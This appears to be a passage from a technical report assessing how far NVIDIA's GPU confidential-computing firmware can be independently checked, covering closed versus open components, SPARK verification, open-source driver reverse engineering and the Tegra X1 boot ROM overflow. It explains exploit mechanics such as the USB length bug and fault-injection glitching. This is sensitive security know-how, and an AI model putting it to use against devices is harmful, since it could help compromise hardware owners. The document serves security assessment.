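For each component, an assessor can ask whether NVIDIA publishes the source code, whether the binary can be downloaded, whether it is encrypted, and whether it can be rebuilt from source. Published source code lets reviewers look for flaws. If they can download the binary, they can archive it and compare releases, and they can disassemble it if it isn't encrypted. If they can also rebuild the binary from source and get the same hash, they know the code they read is the code that runs.

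"Unknown" in the table marks a question to put to NVIDIA.

| Component | Source open? | Binary downloadable? | Encrypted? | Can outsiders rebuild it and match the hash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROMs | No | No, fixed in the chip | Unknown | No |
| FSP firmware | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| FMC | No | Yes, with the driver | Unknown | No |
| GSP-RM | No | Yes, with the driver | Unknown | No |
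| SEC2 firmware | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| VBIOS | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Kernel driver | Yes | Yes | No | They can build it; a match is unknown |
| CUDA user-mode driver | No | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Attestation tools | Yes | Yes | No | They can build them; a match is unknown |

The last column is "No" wherever the source is closed, because nobody can rebuild a program without its source.

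NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware among the protections of Turing and Ampere but does not name the files it encrypts. The FMC and GSP-RM come in the driver package, so an assessor can roughly test whether they are encrypted by compressing them. Ordinary machine code shrinks noticeably, while encrypted data hardly shrinks. Already compressed data also hardly shrinks, so the test can show that a file is at least partly readable but not that it is encrypted.

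### The open kernel modules

NVIDIA offers the five modules of its Linux kernel driver in an open and a proprietary version, both built from the same source. It publishes the open version's code with each release under the MIT and GPLv2 licences. All Blackwell GPUs require the open version. Confidential computing does too, so every customer who uses it on Linux runs a kernel driver with public source code.

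Most customers probably don't compile the open kernel module themselves, because NVIDIA's installer includes precompiled copies. According to SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, a mirror of the project, NVIDIA produces the published source by processing code shared with its proprietary drivers. The installer includes a binary of the part that doesn't depend on the operating system. Anyone who installs the driver this way has to trust that NVIDIA built the binary from the code it published.

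A customer can avoid relying on this by building the modules:

1. Remove any existing NVIDIA driver.
2. Run the installer with the option that leaves out the kernel modules.
3. Download the source code of exactly the same release.
4. Compile and install the modules from that source.

The versions have to match because the kernel driver does not work with CUDA libraries from another release, as NVIDIA explained when it first open-sourced the code in 2022.

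The customer can then record the hash of the compiled modules and have the CPU's attestation check it. This covers the driver, which the GPU's own attestation does not measure. The hash doesn't have to match NVIDIA's copy, since the customer already knows which source the modules came from. The Linux command *modinfo* displays the driver's licence, which shows whether the open or proprietary version is installed, but it can't replace this check because a modified open driver could display the same licence.

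The closed libraries that run inside ordinary programs, including CUDA, are the same with either version of the modules. CUDA handles unencrypted data and session keys, so the customer has to trust closed NVIDIA code inside the virtual machine as well as on the GPU.

### What moved into GSP-RM

NVIDIA could open the kernel driver partly because much of the GPU management now happens in GSP-RM. When several virtual machines share a GPU, the GSP runs a separate partition for each, according to RISC-V International.

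File sizes give a rough idea of how much code moved. The independent blog threedots.ovh lists the proprietary kernel driver's main binary at 44 MB and the open driver's at 6.3 MB. The difference of almost 38 MB overstates how much moved, because the proprietary file also contains firmware for other processors on the GPU. It must also contain code for managing some GPUs without the GSP, since NVIDIA's documentation compares the open modules with the proprietary ones running without it.

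A reviewer of the open driver can therefore see which commands the driver sends to the GPU but not how the GPU carries them out. In the key exchange described earlier, for example, a reviewer can read the code that picks the driver's secret number *a* and check that it uses a sound source of random numbers, but the code that picks the GPU's secret number *b* is closed. If the GPU's random numbers were predictable, the host could guess *b* and compute the shared secret from the number *g*ᵃ mod *p*, which the driver sends unencrypted. The driver could not detect this, because a number computed from a predictable *b* looks like any other.

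### nvTrust and the attestation tools

The rest of NVIDIA's open code for confidential computing is mostly in a public repository, NVIDIA's *nvTrust*, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A version from the H100's early-access period, when NVIDIA still advised customers to test with synthetic data only, has three groups of programs:

- **Guest tools** run in the confidential virtual machine. They include the local verifier and a software development kit (SDK) for attestation.
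- **Host tools** switch the GPU's confidential mode on or off and start a confidential virtual machine.
- **Infrastructure** is the outside code with which NVIDIA tested its system, including the Linux kernel with patches for the GPU, the KVM hypervisor, and OVMF, the firmware that starts a virtual machine.

CENSUS could not rebuild the start-up firmware of its Google Cloud virtual machine. The infrastructure code could help with this problem, since a company that runs its own servers could build its own start-up firmware, OVMF, from published source and record the hash.

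By early 2026, NVIDIA had deprecated the Python SDK and the stand-alone local verifier, and it directed customers to a new C++ SDK and a command-line tool. NVIDIA's documentation lists the new SDK under the same Apache licence. An assessor who reads the source should check that it belongs to the tool the customer will use.

The code in the repository runs on the customer's or operator's computers and does not include the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA runs the remote verifier, the manifest service and the revocation service on its own servers, and customers cannot confirm which programs those servers are running.

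Outsiders can write their own tools with what NVIDIA has published. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces one such tool, written in the Go programming language by Confident Security, a company that sells private AI inference. The library collects evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and from NVSwitches. It is a second implementation of the customer's side, but it uses NVIDIA's own libraries to reach the hardware and sends the evidence to NVIDIA's remote service for verification.

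### What patents and papers add

NVIDIA's white papers describe the design in general terms, and its patents go into more detail. Gu and colleagues used two patent applications from 2023 and a patent granted in 2025 to interpret what they saw in the drivers. Some of their account of the hardware depends on the patents, including their description of how SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the memory becomes visible on the bus. The driver's code shows commands going to SEC2, but an outsider cannot observe the reset inside the chip.

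Technical articles are more useful than patents when they make a testable claim. The register scan by Gu and colleagues tested one that NVIDIA's engineers had made in *Communications of the ACM*. The only public clues about the registers that remain visible to the host are the few fields that the open driver and nvTrust mention.

### NVIDIA's account of its design

Adam Zabrocki, NVIDIA's director of offensive security, and Marko Mitic, who manages its core RISC-V team, explained the company's approach to security in August 2025 at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences in Las Vegas. They argued that a company with more than a billion RISC-V cores in use has to rule out whole classes of flaws in advance and limit the damage from the rest, rather than rely on finding and fixing flaws one at a time.

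The separation kernel divides the software on a core into partitions, much as a hypervisor separates virtual machines. According to Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025), a blog account of the Black Hat talk, each partition has its own signed configuration, and hardware enforces its boundaries. If an attacker takes over one partition, the others should keep working safely.

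This could matter a great deal for attestation. According to the forum reply mentioned earlier, the GSP signs the reports in a partition reserved for that purpose. If that is correct and GSP-RM runs in a different partition, the separation kernel separates the signing key from the much larger GSP-RM.

The other protections are mostly hardware features:

- **Pointer masking** makes a core ignore the top bits of a memory address, so that software can store a label there. Security Point Break describes it as scrambling addresses, which is a different technique.
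- **Memory tagging** gives each block of memory a label and compares it with the label in the address. A mismatch exposes a program that has strayed outside its own block. With four-bit labels there are 16 possibilities, so a stray access with a random label would still go unnoticed one time in 16.
- **Control-flow integrity** checks that a program jumps only to permitted places. It makes it harder for an attacker who has corrupted memory to take over the program.
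- **IOPMP** (I/O physical memory protection) limits which memory a core's neighbours, such as copy units, can reach.
- **Glitch countermeasures** protect against fault injection.

Some of these features may be missing from GPUs that customers already have. The talk's abstract lists the separation kernel, pointer masking, IOPMP and secure boot as things NVIDIA had created, but puts memory tagging and control-flow integrity under the question of what comes next. Zabrocki's conference biography also mentions memory tagging as current work. Security Point Break and a conference summary of Zabrocki's Black Hat talk present all of these features as part of the existing design. The abstract is closer to the source, and Hopper had been on sale for years by then. An assessor should ask NVIDIA which features are present and switched on in the exact GPU model.

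NVIDIA's RISC-V cores belong to a standard subsystem called Peregrine. RISC-V International reports that more than 30 applications share its boot code, operating system, separation kernel and libraries. A proof or repair in the shared code therefore helps all of them, though a flaw there could also affect them all.

### What SPARK can prove

NVIDIA writes some of its most sensitive firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada. Programmers add "contracts" to the code, including preconditions, which state what must be true before a function runs, and postconditions, which state what will be true afterwards. A tool called GNATprove then tries to prove mathematically that the code satisfies its contracts for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can only try some of them.

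Suppose a function must check that a block of data ends before address 100. It adds the block's starting address to its size and compares the sum with 100. If the computer stores the sum in eight bits, values above 255 wrap around, starting again from zero. A block of size 10 that starts at 250 should end at 260, but the computer stores 4. Because 4 is less than 100, the check passes, and an attacker can write outside the permitted area.

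Much embedded firmware is written in C, which allows this wrap-around for unsigned numbers. With SPARK's ordinary integers, GNATprove requires proof that the sum always fits. The programmer would have to rewrite the check, for example by first confirming that the starting address is below 100 and then comparing the size with the remaining space.

The proof still depends on which properties the programmer specifies. If the limit should have been 100 but the programmer typed 200, the code would be wrong even though it had no overflow. GNATprove could find this mistake only if a contract specified the correct limit, and the proof would succeed if the contract also contained 200.

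For this reason, "verified in SPARK" can mean several things. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from the company that sells the tools, distinguishes five levels:

| Level | What the developer establishes |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's rules |
| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before giving it a value |
| Silver | The program has no run-time errors, such as overflows or accesses outside an array |
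| Gold | The program also has certain important properties chosen by the developer |
| Platinum | The program does everything in its full specification |

Developers run GNATprove with the same settings for Silver and Gold but write different contracts, so an assessor needs to see the contracts to know what a successful proof means.

### How NVIDIA uses it

NVIDIA tried SPARK in late 2018. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study based on interviews with NVIDIA staff, describes how a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs from C to SPARK in three months. One was the root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other changed the size of protected memory regions. NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK when the trial ended and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022.

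By then, NVIDIA was using SPARK for the code that checks the authenticity of the GPU's firmware image, and for parts of its boot ROMs and an isolation kernel. These are sensible choices because the programs are small and handle data from possible attackers, and boot ROMs cannot be repaired later. James Xu, who managed GPU software security at NVIDIA, estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities cannot occur in SPARK. Cameron Buschardt, who designed the embedded operating system, compared SPARK modules with their C equivalents and found no loss of speed.

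AdaCore has an interest in a favourable account, but the case study does report difficulties. Buschardt's first attempts to prove complex algorithms were "disastrous", and Xu found that development took somewhat longer. NVIDIA's teams therefore generally used SPARK for smaller programs. GSP-RM, which accepts nearly 1,600 types of command, is not small, and the case study does not list it among the programs in SPARK.

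The accounts differ on how much of the separation kernel NVIDIA has verified. The conference summary of the Black Hat talk describes the whole kernel as formally verified. The case study refers only to "formally verified components" of an isolation kernel, which is probably the same kernel. NVIDIA may have finished verifying it between 2022 and 2025. If so, GPUs with older firmware may still run the partly verified version.

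### What a proof of the separation kernel would cover

The main job of a separation kernel is to keep each partition out of the others' memory. If *M*₁ is the set of addresses that partition 1 can use and *M*₂ is the set for partition 2, then the two sets should have no address in common:

*M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ = ∅

Developers can prove this by showing that the statement is true when the kernel starts and that no kernel function can make it false. It then stays true no matter how many functions the kernel runs or in what order. Areas that partitions are supposed to share need separate rules.

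A proof like this would be strong evidence against mistakes in the kernel's own code. It would leave several other ways to fail:

The kernel can only contain a flaw in GSP-RM, which runs in one of the partitions. Containment may not help much if that partition already has the access an attacker wants, and GSP-RM needs access to much of the GPU to do its job.

**The configuration.** If NVIDIA signs a configuration that gives a partition too much memory, a correct kernel will enforce the wrong boundary.

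In AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025), Mitic explains that when a program calls C or assembly code, SPARK can prove the call's preconditions. Programmers have to test the postconditions, because the other code offers no guarantees. A kernel typically needs some assembly to switch between partitions.

**The hardware.** The proof assumes that the core executes its instructions correctly and that the memory protection works. Fault injection breaks the first assumption.

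Moy notes in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) that GNATprove does not check whether a program will run out of memory or meet its deadlines. An ordinary proof of memory separation also would not rule out timing leaks, in which the time one partition takes reveals information to another.

NVIDIA has published a detailed development process for SPARK software in cars, which shows how such assumptions arise. Its *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* explains which step satisfies each of GNATprove's assumptions. But *Prerequisites and Assumptions* takes for granted that code in other languages follows SPARK's rules for shared data. *Unit Implementation* also lets developers switch SPARK off or skip the proof for part of a program, although it advises them not to start that way and no longer counts the result as "clean SPARK".

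These are reasonable allowances for a large project, though the documents don't show whether the GPU teams follow the same process. They do give reason to ask NVIDIA for a list of the parts it has excluded from proof and the assumptions it makes about everything else.

### NVIDIA's own attack teams

NVIDIA has an offensive security team that tries to break the company's products before outsiders do. At DEF CON in 2021, Zabrocki and a colleague, Alex Matrosov, described an exercise that is the best public example of the team's work on NVIDIA's RISC-V cores.

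They set out to attack NVIDIA firmware written in SPARK. According to Moy, they extended Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into something like source code, to handle programs from the SPARK compiler. They found no way in through the firmware itself, but while studying the code they noticed a problem in the RISC-V specification.

*Glitching RISC-V chips* (Matrosov and Zabrocki, 2021) explains that the RISC-V specification was ambiguous about MTVEC, the register that holds the address a core jumps to when an error or other interruption occurs. This ambiguity could make chips vulnerable to fault injection, and Matrosov and Zabrocki used a glitch to exploit it on an NVIDIA chip.

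AdaCore's Moy sees the exercise as a success for SPARK because the attackers had to look beyond the software. That is fair, but one team's failure to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than a proof. The exercise also shows that someone with physical access could defeat an NVIDIA chip even if its firmware had no run-time errors. NVIDIA has since hardened its cores but has not published test results.

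The team has also published work on other companies' products. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of baseboard management controllers and nine working exploits. This is good evidence of the team's skill, but it reveals little about the GPU's firmware. To judge that firmware, a customer would want to know what the team attacked in it, how long it spent and what it found.

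### Outside reviews

An independent reviewer with access to the source code could answer many of these questions. In 2023, the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, set up a programme for such reviews called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). According to the *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page, one aim is to overcome the competitive objections that stop companies from sharing source code with testers.

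Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe how it works at NCC Group, one of the approved reviewers. The reviewer first checks or writes a threat model, then examines the product at one of three scopes. Each scope includes the ones before it:

| Scope | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws that could compromise a single component, often by reading its source code |
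| 2 | Trust between components, such as a main processor and a protected environment |
| 3 | Resistance to physical attack, including fault injection and leaks through side channels |

A GPU's security processors need the third scope, because NVIDIA's threat model includes operators with physical access. Kondziela and colleagues report that they recently tried to bypass secure boot on another device by fault injection and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. IOActive (2026), another reviewer, recommends going further for roots of trust and security processors, and ideally also reviewing the RTL, the circuit description from which a manufacturer makes the chip.

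The public learns only part of the result. The reviewer gives the detailed report to the manufacturer, who can fix the flaws and ask for a second test. The manufacturer then decides whether to publish a short report. IOActive likewise keeps its final report confidential and provides a signed short version for publication. Reviewers can refuse to issue the short report if the manufacturer withheld too much information.

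SAFE reviews have no pass mark, so a published report shows that a review took place and lists any problems that remain open. Each report applies to one combination of product and firmware version, and a new release needs a follow-up review. A review's scope can also be narrow. IOActive's public example, for the memory maker SK hynix, covers only threat modelling.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA has put Hopper or Blackwell GPU firmware through a SAFE review. An assessor can search the programme's public GitHub repository for the exact GPU and firmware version. Even if there is no report, NVIDIA may have commissioned a review and kept the result private. Xu mentions external auditors who examine NVIDIA's code, so the company evidently shows some of it to outsiders.

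### Which claims a customer can check

Most of NVIDIA's claims about its closed firmware are plausible, and several have some public support. The table shows which ones a determined customer could check and which the customer would have to accept on trust.

| NVIDIA's claim | What a customer can check | What rests on NVIDIA's word |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel driver is open | Read it, compile it and attest the result | That the ready-made copy comes from the same source |
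| The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA | Offer the GPU an altered FMC and see whether it refuses | How the GPU protects the public key |
| The separation kernel is formally verified | Nothing without the source and contracts | Which parts NVIDIA verified, and for which properties |
| Cores have pointer masking and similar protections | Read the public RISC-V specifications; look for the instructions in any unencrypted firmware | Whether each core has the features and uses them |
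| The chip resists glitches | Pay a laboratory to attack a GPU | How the countermeasures work and how NVIDIA tested them |
| In-house teams attack the firmware | Read their public talks and articles | What they found in current GPU firmware |

Some of these checks are expensive. A successful attack would also be far more informative than a failed one, because a better-equipped attacker might still glitch a GPU that one laboratory could not.

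A large customer may be able to get more information from NVIDIA than the public can. Buschardt told AdaCore that NVIDIA can show customers proof that its code meets a specification, and that some customers review its security closely. A company about to buy thousands of GPUs could ask, under a confidentiality agreement, for the contracts and the list of unproved code in the separation kernel, and for the full report of any outside review. If NVIDIA refuses, the customer should treat the verification as a sign of careful engineering, but not as a guarantee about the firmware in its own GPUs.

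## What open-source driver developers worked out for themselves

Volunteers started the open-source driver Nouveau in 2005 as a set of patches to nv, NVIDIA's basic open-source driver for two-dimensional graphics. NVIDIA didn't open the source of its Linux kernel driver until 2022 and gave the volunteers almost no documentation, so they worked out by experiment how the hardware behaved. Developers around the project collected their findings in envytools, a set of hardware notes and analysis programs that covers Falcon's proprietary instruction set.

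### How they studied the hardware

An early tool, REnouveau, ran small graphics tests and recorded which of the card's registers changed. If two tests differed only in the colour of a triangle, for example, a register whose value differed probably held the colour. Nouveau's developers described this as clean-room reverse engineering and added, "We do not disassemble binaries."

Tracing revealed more, because it also captured the order of events. The Linux tool mmiotrace records how NVIDIA's proprietary driver reads and writes the card's registers. Some writes copied firmware to the card, so a trace could contain a whole Falcon program. Nouveau's *Context Switching Firmware* explains how users could find the right writes, convert the numbers to binary and save them as a firmware file. Users also had to check that the file was a plausible size, because the addresses could vary.

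Developers could then disassemble the firmware, turning its bytes back into readable instructions. REnouveau's rule against disassembly evidently did not apply to envytools, which includes a disassembler called envydis. The envytools *envydis and envyas documentation* gives Falcon support three stars for completeness, one fewer than the highest rating in the list.

Developers checked their interpretations by experimenting on real cards. *REclock* (2014), a set of conference slides, describes how a Nouveau developer worked out how to change a GPU's memory speed while the GPU was running. The driver waits until the screen is between two frames, pauses the GPU's engines, sets the new clock and timing values, resets the parts that depend on the clock, and resumes the engines. The developer tested this on two cards with the game Portal. On one of them, a GT 240, the memory clock rose from 324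 to 1,000 MHz. *Reverse engineering power management on NVIDIA GPUs* (Peres, 2013) catalogues many of the related power-saving features.

### What they learned about Falcon

According to envytools' *ISA*, a Falcon has sixteen 32-bit general registers, and its instructions are two to four bytes long. The top two bits of the first byte show whether an instruction works on 8, 16 or 32 bits, or has no operand size. *ISA* also gives timings, such as one clock cycle for an addition and 30 to 33 for a division.

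The developers established, for example, how to find the size of a Falcon's code memory. The host reads the register 0x108 bytes above the start of the Falcon's registers, takes the lowest nine bits and multiplies them by 256. If those bits contain 64, the code memory holds 64 × 256 = 16,384 bytes. The host can change this memory only in pages of 256 bytes, so the register evidently counts pages. The notes do not record which experiment revealed this, but anyone with a suitable older card can repeat the reading.

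The developers also distinguished several versions of the hardware, which envytools lists with what changed in each.

| Falcon version | First used in | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | G98, MCP77, MCP79 | Original design |
| 3 | GT215 | Simple virtual memory for code, new instructions |
| 4 | GF119, some engines | 24-bit code addresses, debugging, something unidentified |
| 4.1 | GK110, some engines | Unknown |
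| 5 | GK208, some engines | New instruction encoding |

The notes have gaps beyond this table. Several entries in the instruction tables contain only question marks, and every section of envytools' *Memory interface* consists of the words "write me". The notes are therefore good evidence for what they cover, but not a complete specification.

Open-source developers learned enough to write their own firmware. Herbst (2016), in *[PATCH v2 3/4] subdev/pmu/fuc*, patched the firmware for the power management unit (PMU), the Falcon that handles jobs such as fan control. The patch added a way to read performance counters and included rebuilt firmware for five groups of GPUs, covering Falcon versions 3, 4 and 5. Nouveau's users could read and change the source of the PMU program on those GPUs.

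Recent GPUs are harder to study this way. According to envytools' *IO space*, the host reaches a Falcon's control registers through a window called BAR0. The H100 hides most of that window in confidential mode. Outsiders can still experiment when confidential mode is off, but their results may not hold when it is on.

### NVIDIA starts to require signatures

In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (September 2014), NVIDIA engineer Ritger told Nouveau's developers that only Falcon firmware signed by NVIDIA would be able to use some functions of its Maxwell chips. Ritger described the restricted set as small but expected it to grow in later generations. The change began with the second Maxwell generation, the GM2xx chips, according to *nouveau*, a slide deck by Red Hat engineer Airlie.

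The developers still knew how to write Falcon programs, but they lacked NVIDIA's private key, so the chip would not give their programs the privileges they needed. Until NVIDIA supplied signed firmware, Nouveau could only drive the display on GeForce 900 cards, without hardware acceleration, according to Slashdot's *NVIDIA's New GPUs Are Very Open-Source Unfriendly*.

The first binaries arrived on 15 February 2016, about seventeen months after Ritger's message. Courbot (2016), in *[PREVIEW] GM200/GM204 signed firmware for Nouveau*, apologised for the delay on NVIDIA's behalf and released two kinds of program. One ran the graphics engine. The other, a signed loader, ran on the PMU, set up a write-protected region in GPU memory, and verified and loaded the graphics firmware there.

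NVIDIA had built this loader specially for Nouveau, and it could load only the graphics firmware. Nouveau still had no usable firmware for the PMU's normal work. But Phoronix's *That Was Fast* reports that the lead developer had games running by the end of release day, so the signatures had clearly been the main obstacle to 3D graphics.

### Who may distribute the binaries

A Linux distribution needs both a copy of the firmware and permission to include it. Ritger had raised this in 2014, when NVIDIA wanted to make its firmware "officially redistributable" separately from the rest of its driver. On 23 February 2016, Courbot (2016), in *[GIT,PULL] Signed firmware for NVIDIA Maxwell 2 GPUs* asked the maintainers of linux-firmware to add the new files to this shared collection, from which distributions take most of their firmware. The maintainers accepted files for three desktop chips and the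 GPU in the Tegra X1, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA's Signed Firmware Blobs Land In Linux-Firmware Git*.

In later slides, however, Herbst and Peres complain that signed firmware is "accessible publicly but not redistributable". They probably mean the firmware that NVIDIA had not released for Nouveau, such as the PMU firmware. Users could extract it from NVIDIA's driver package, but Nouveau could not ship it. For Pascal, the generation after Maxwell, NVIDIA released most of the graphics firmware about a year after launch, but even then had not provided the power management firmware.

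NVIDIA's proprietary driver contains its own firmware, so its engineers can change both together. But Courbot pointed out that the kernel has to keep supporting old versions of Nouveau, so a firmware update must not break them. NVIDIA therefore supplied separate firmware for Nouveau. By 2022, according to Airlie, several of these versions had diverged from NVIDIA's own, and only NVIDIA could really debug them.

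### How developers lost control of the clocks

NVIDIA GPUs start at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it. On second-generation Maxwell cards, Nouveau's developers could change the clock speed but not control the fan. Nouveau lists fan control as needing "high-secure firmware". A faster GPU produces more heat, so raising the clock speed without fan control could overheat the card.

Because of this restriction, Herbst's 32 patches for the GeForce 900 series were meant only for laptops, cards without fans and cards whose owners cooled them some other way, according to Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst*. Most desktop users were left with a slow card, and Airlie wrote that this made it hard to justify further work on the driver.

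This history is modest evidence that NVIDIA's signature checks worked in everyday use. Skilled developers had the cards, knew how to write the firmware and had good reason to run it, yet they waited years for NVIDIA's. However, they were trying to build a driver that distributions could ship, not to break the chip's security, so their experience is only weak evidence of how well the checks would resist an attacker.

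### Sending messages to GSP-RM

NVIDIA introduced GSP-RM with its 515 driver series for Turing and later GPUs, starting with data-centre models. According to Airlie, NVIDIA moved its "secrets" to the GSP before opening the kernel driver.

An open driver can now rely on GSP-RM for work it once had to do itself. Nouveau's feature table marks fan control on the newest cards as done, with the note "Managed by firmware". LinuxBot's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver* reports that by June 2026 Nouveau also supported Hopper and Blackwell through the GSP.

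The developers regained functions they had lost but could not inspect or change the code that performed them. A Nouveau user with a Kepler card, two generations before Pascal, can read the PMU firmware but gets less help from NVIDIA, while a user with a Blackwell card gets NVIDIA's own hardware management and has to trust it.

Airlie also noted that the large firmware files swell the small temporary file system Linux loads at start-up, and that NVIDIA does not promise to keep the format of GSP-RM's messages the same between releases. Customers who use an open driver other than NVIDIA's may therefore have to wait for its developers to adapt it before they can install a GSP-RM release that fixes a security flaw.

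### Nova and its documentation

Airlie suggested a new driver that would support only GPUs with a GSP, and Nova takes this approach. Airlie thought the Linux kernel could not accept NVIDIA's open kernel modules, which are a fork of its proprietary driver. Nova's developers work within the kernel project and write the driver in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors that C allows.

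Nova is still unfinished. In late May 2026, its code for booting Hopper and Blackwell was only a placeholder, according to the kernel patch *[PATCH v7 1/4] gpu* (2026). By August, developers were preparing Linux 7.3 improvements for those GPUs, according to Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support*. In *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*, Maldonado (2026) expects part of the support for sharing a GPU between virtual machines in Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6.

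Many of the people who work on Nova are NVIDIA employees. Courbot, whom Herbst and Peres had listed as having left the company, now works on Nova from an NVIDIA email address. NVIDIA also hired Ben Skeggs, Nouveau's former lead developer, in 2024. The company therefore contributes far more knowledge than it did in 2014, but the public documentation is also less independent of NVIDIA.

The NVIDIA engineer who added the description of Falcon to the kernel documentation stated that all the information came from public sources, including Nouveau's code (Fernandes, 2025, *Documentation*). NVIDIA was thus partly repeating what outsiders had already found, so the description should not count as a second independent source. It is still useful because NVIDIA's engineers could correct mistakes. The later page on the FSP has no such statement, and it includes details of the settings protocol that may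 have come from inside the company.

In the review of that page in June 2026, Courbot asked Wang whether the first step of the Ampere boot belonged to the GSP instead of SEC2. Wang explained that the simplified diagram started with SEC2's boot ROM and left out FWSEC, which runs on the GSP before Booter. Courbot accepted the page unchanged, so anyone who relies on the diagram alone would miss FWSEC, a program with heavy secure privileges.

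### What the kernel pages add to the boot chain

The Linux kernel documentation on FWSEC maps out the program's image in the card's flash memory, using an Ampere chip as the example. The map answers, or helps to answer, several questions about the boot:

- **Where does the host's data enter?** The image has an interface with buffers for commands and results, which the driver uses to run the FRTS command. FWSEC handles this input with heavy secure privileges, so a reviewer looking for flaws should examine it early.
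- **How might revocation work?** The image has room for several 384-byte signatures, a count of them and a field for their versions. Different signatures could match different revocation levels in the fuses. This fits the earlier interpretation of the fuse register, though the documentation does not explain the field.
- **What clears the memory?** FWSEC initialises the GPU's memory for error correction before the driver loads. On consumer GPUs it clears only part at first and the rest in the background, and the driver must not use the remainder until that has finished.

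At least some form of the IO-PMP protection that NVIDIA presented in 2025 predates Hopper. The Linux kernel documentation on Falcon includes an IO-PMP unit in its diagram, which is based on Ampere and earlier designs. According to the same page, a modern Falcon may contain a RISC-V core that can run both RISC-V and Falcon code, so a reviewer cannot tell from the name "Falcon" which disassembler to use.

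For Hopper and Blackwell, Nova's code covers only the driver's side of the boot. The patch series *[PATCH v3 00/30] gpu* has separate steps for extracting the FMC's signature, sending the chain-of-trust message and waiting for the GSP to leave a "lockdown". A reviewer can read the code to confirm that the driver waits, and run it to see when the wait ends, but what the GSP does during the lockdown depends on closed firmware.

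Nova is also a poor guide to confidential mode, because the version of Hubbard's patch described earlier does not set up an SPDM session. To study that mode, an assessor has to read NVIDIA's own open kernel driver, as Gu and colleagues did.

### Reverse engineering with AI

The nvdriver reverse-engineering project has produced a Rust replacement for the main module of NVIDIA's Linux kernel driver, which its developers wrote with the help of AI, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026). Existing CUDA programs can run on it unchanged. It removes limits that NVIDIA imposes in software, such as those on the number of video encoding sessions and on direct transfers between consumer GPUs.

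The developers list support for nine GPU generations, from Maxwell to Rubin. When Mark Bartlett read the code and issue reports for InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You*, the developers had verified only the V100 on real hardware. For the other families, they had compared their code with NVIDIA's machine code in an emulator, which can show that the two give the same results in the tested cases but not that a GPU will start. Users reported that the GPU's firmware never started on one Ada chip and one Turing chip.

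The project still uses NVIDIA's closed CUDA libraries and firmware. It extracts the firmware from NVIDIA's 580 driver package, so it doesn't need to distribute the firmware itself. By default, it raises the V100's memory clock from 877.5 to 1,107 MHz, and one user's card hung and produced invalid results at that speed.

Limits that NVIDIA enforces only in the driver are weak, because someone who controls the computer can replace the driver. For each protection, an assessor should ask whether hardware or signed firmware enforces it. AI may also make unencrypted GPU firmware easier for both attackers and reviewers to analyse, although nvdriver replaced a kernel driver, not the signed firmware.

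### How an assessor can use this work

The open drivers are most useful for testing what NVIDIA's firmware accepts. A laboratory could modify Nouveau or Nova to send messages to GSP-RM with impossible sizes or in the wrong order, and see whether the firmware rejects them. A crash would reveal a flaw to investigate, but a rejection would show only that the firmware handled that one case correctly. The laboratory could also compare the firmware files in successive releases and use the driver's code to work out which processor runs each one.

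A reviewer can learn little from the message formats and boot order about what the signed firmware does once it runs, and would need the source code or a readable binary to find out. Envydis can disassemble Falcon programs and ordinary RISC-V tools can handle the newer ones, but neither works on encrypted code without the key. Researchers studying the Falcon in a games console ran into a similar limit. They used envytools to disassemble its firmware but needed more than that to make progress (hexkyz, 2021).

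## The Tegra X1 boot ROM flaw and the attempted repair

Nintendo released the Switch, a games console built on NVIDIA's Tegra X1, in 2017. Tegra chips combine a CPU, a GPU and various small controllers on one piece of silicon. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the X1's boot ROM that let anyone with physical access to a Switch take control of it before its first security check. NVIDIA and Nintendo then tried to restore security using a Falcon core, but researchers broke that protection too.

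### A copy with the wrong length

On the X1, a small core called the Boot and Power Management Processor runs the boot ROM. The boot ROM normally loads the next program from the device's storage and checks its signature. If it finds no valid program, it enters a USB recovery mode, which manufacturers use to install the first software and to rescue devices that no longer start. Someone with the device can also force it into this mode, for example with a combination of buttons. Every device sold has this mode, but on secured devices it accepts only signed commands.

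*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) traces the mistake to a part of the recovery code unrelated to signatures. Every USB device has to answer routine requests from the computer it is plugged into, such as a request for its status. The computer gives the maximum length it will accept, and the device should send that much or as much as it has, whichever is less. A status reply is two bytes long. For a few kinds of request, however, the ROM used the computer's maximum as the amount of data it had, so the step that should have picked the smaller number compared the maximum with itself. The computer could therefore make the ROM copy up to 65,535 bytes into a much smaller buffer.

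The copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote the stack, where a processor keeps the addresses it will return to when it finishes a function. The sender controlled much of the copied data because the ROM stores an incoming recovery message before checking its signature. An attacker could therefore replace a return address and make the processor run their own program without ever reaching the signature check, which was itself sound.

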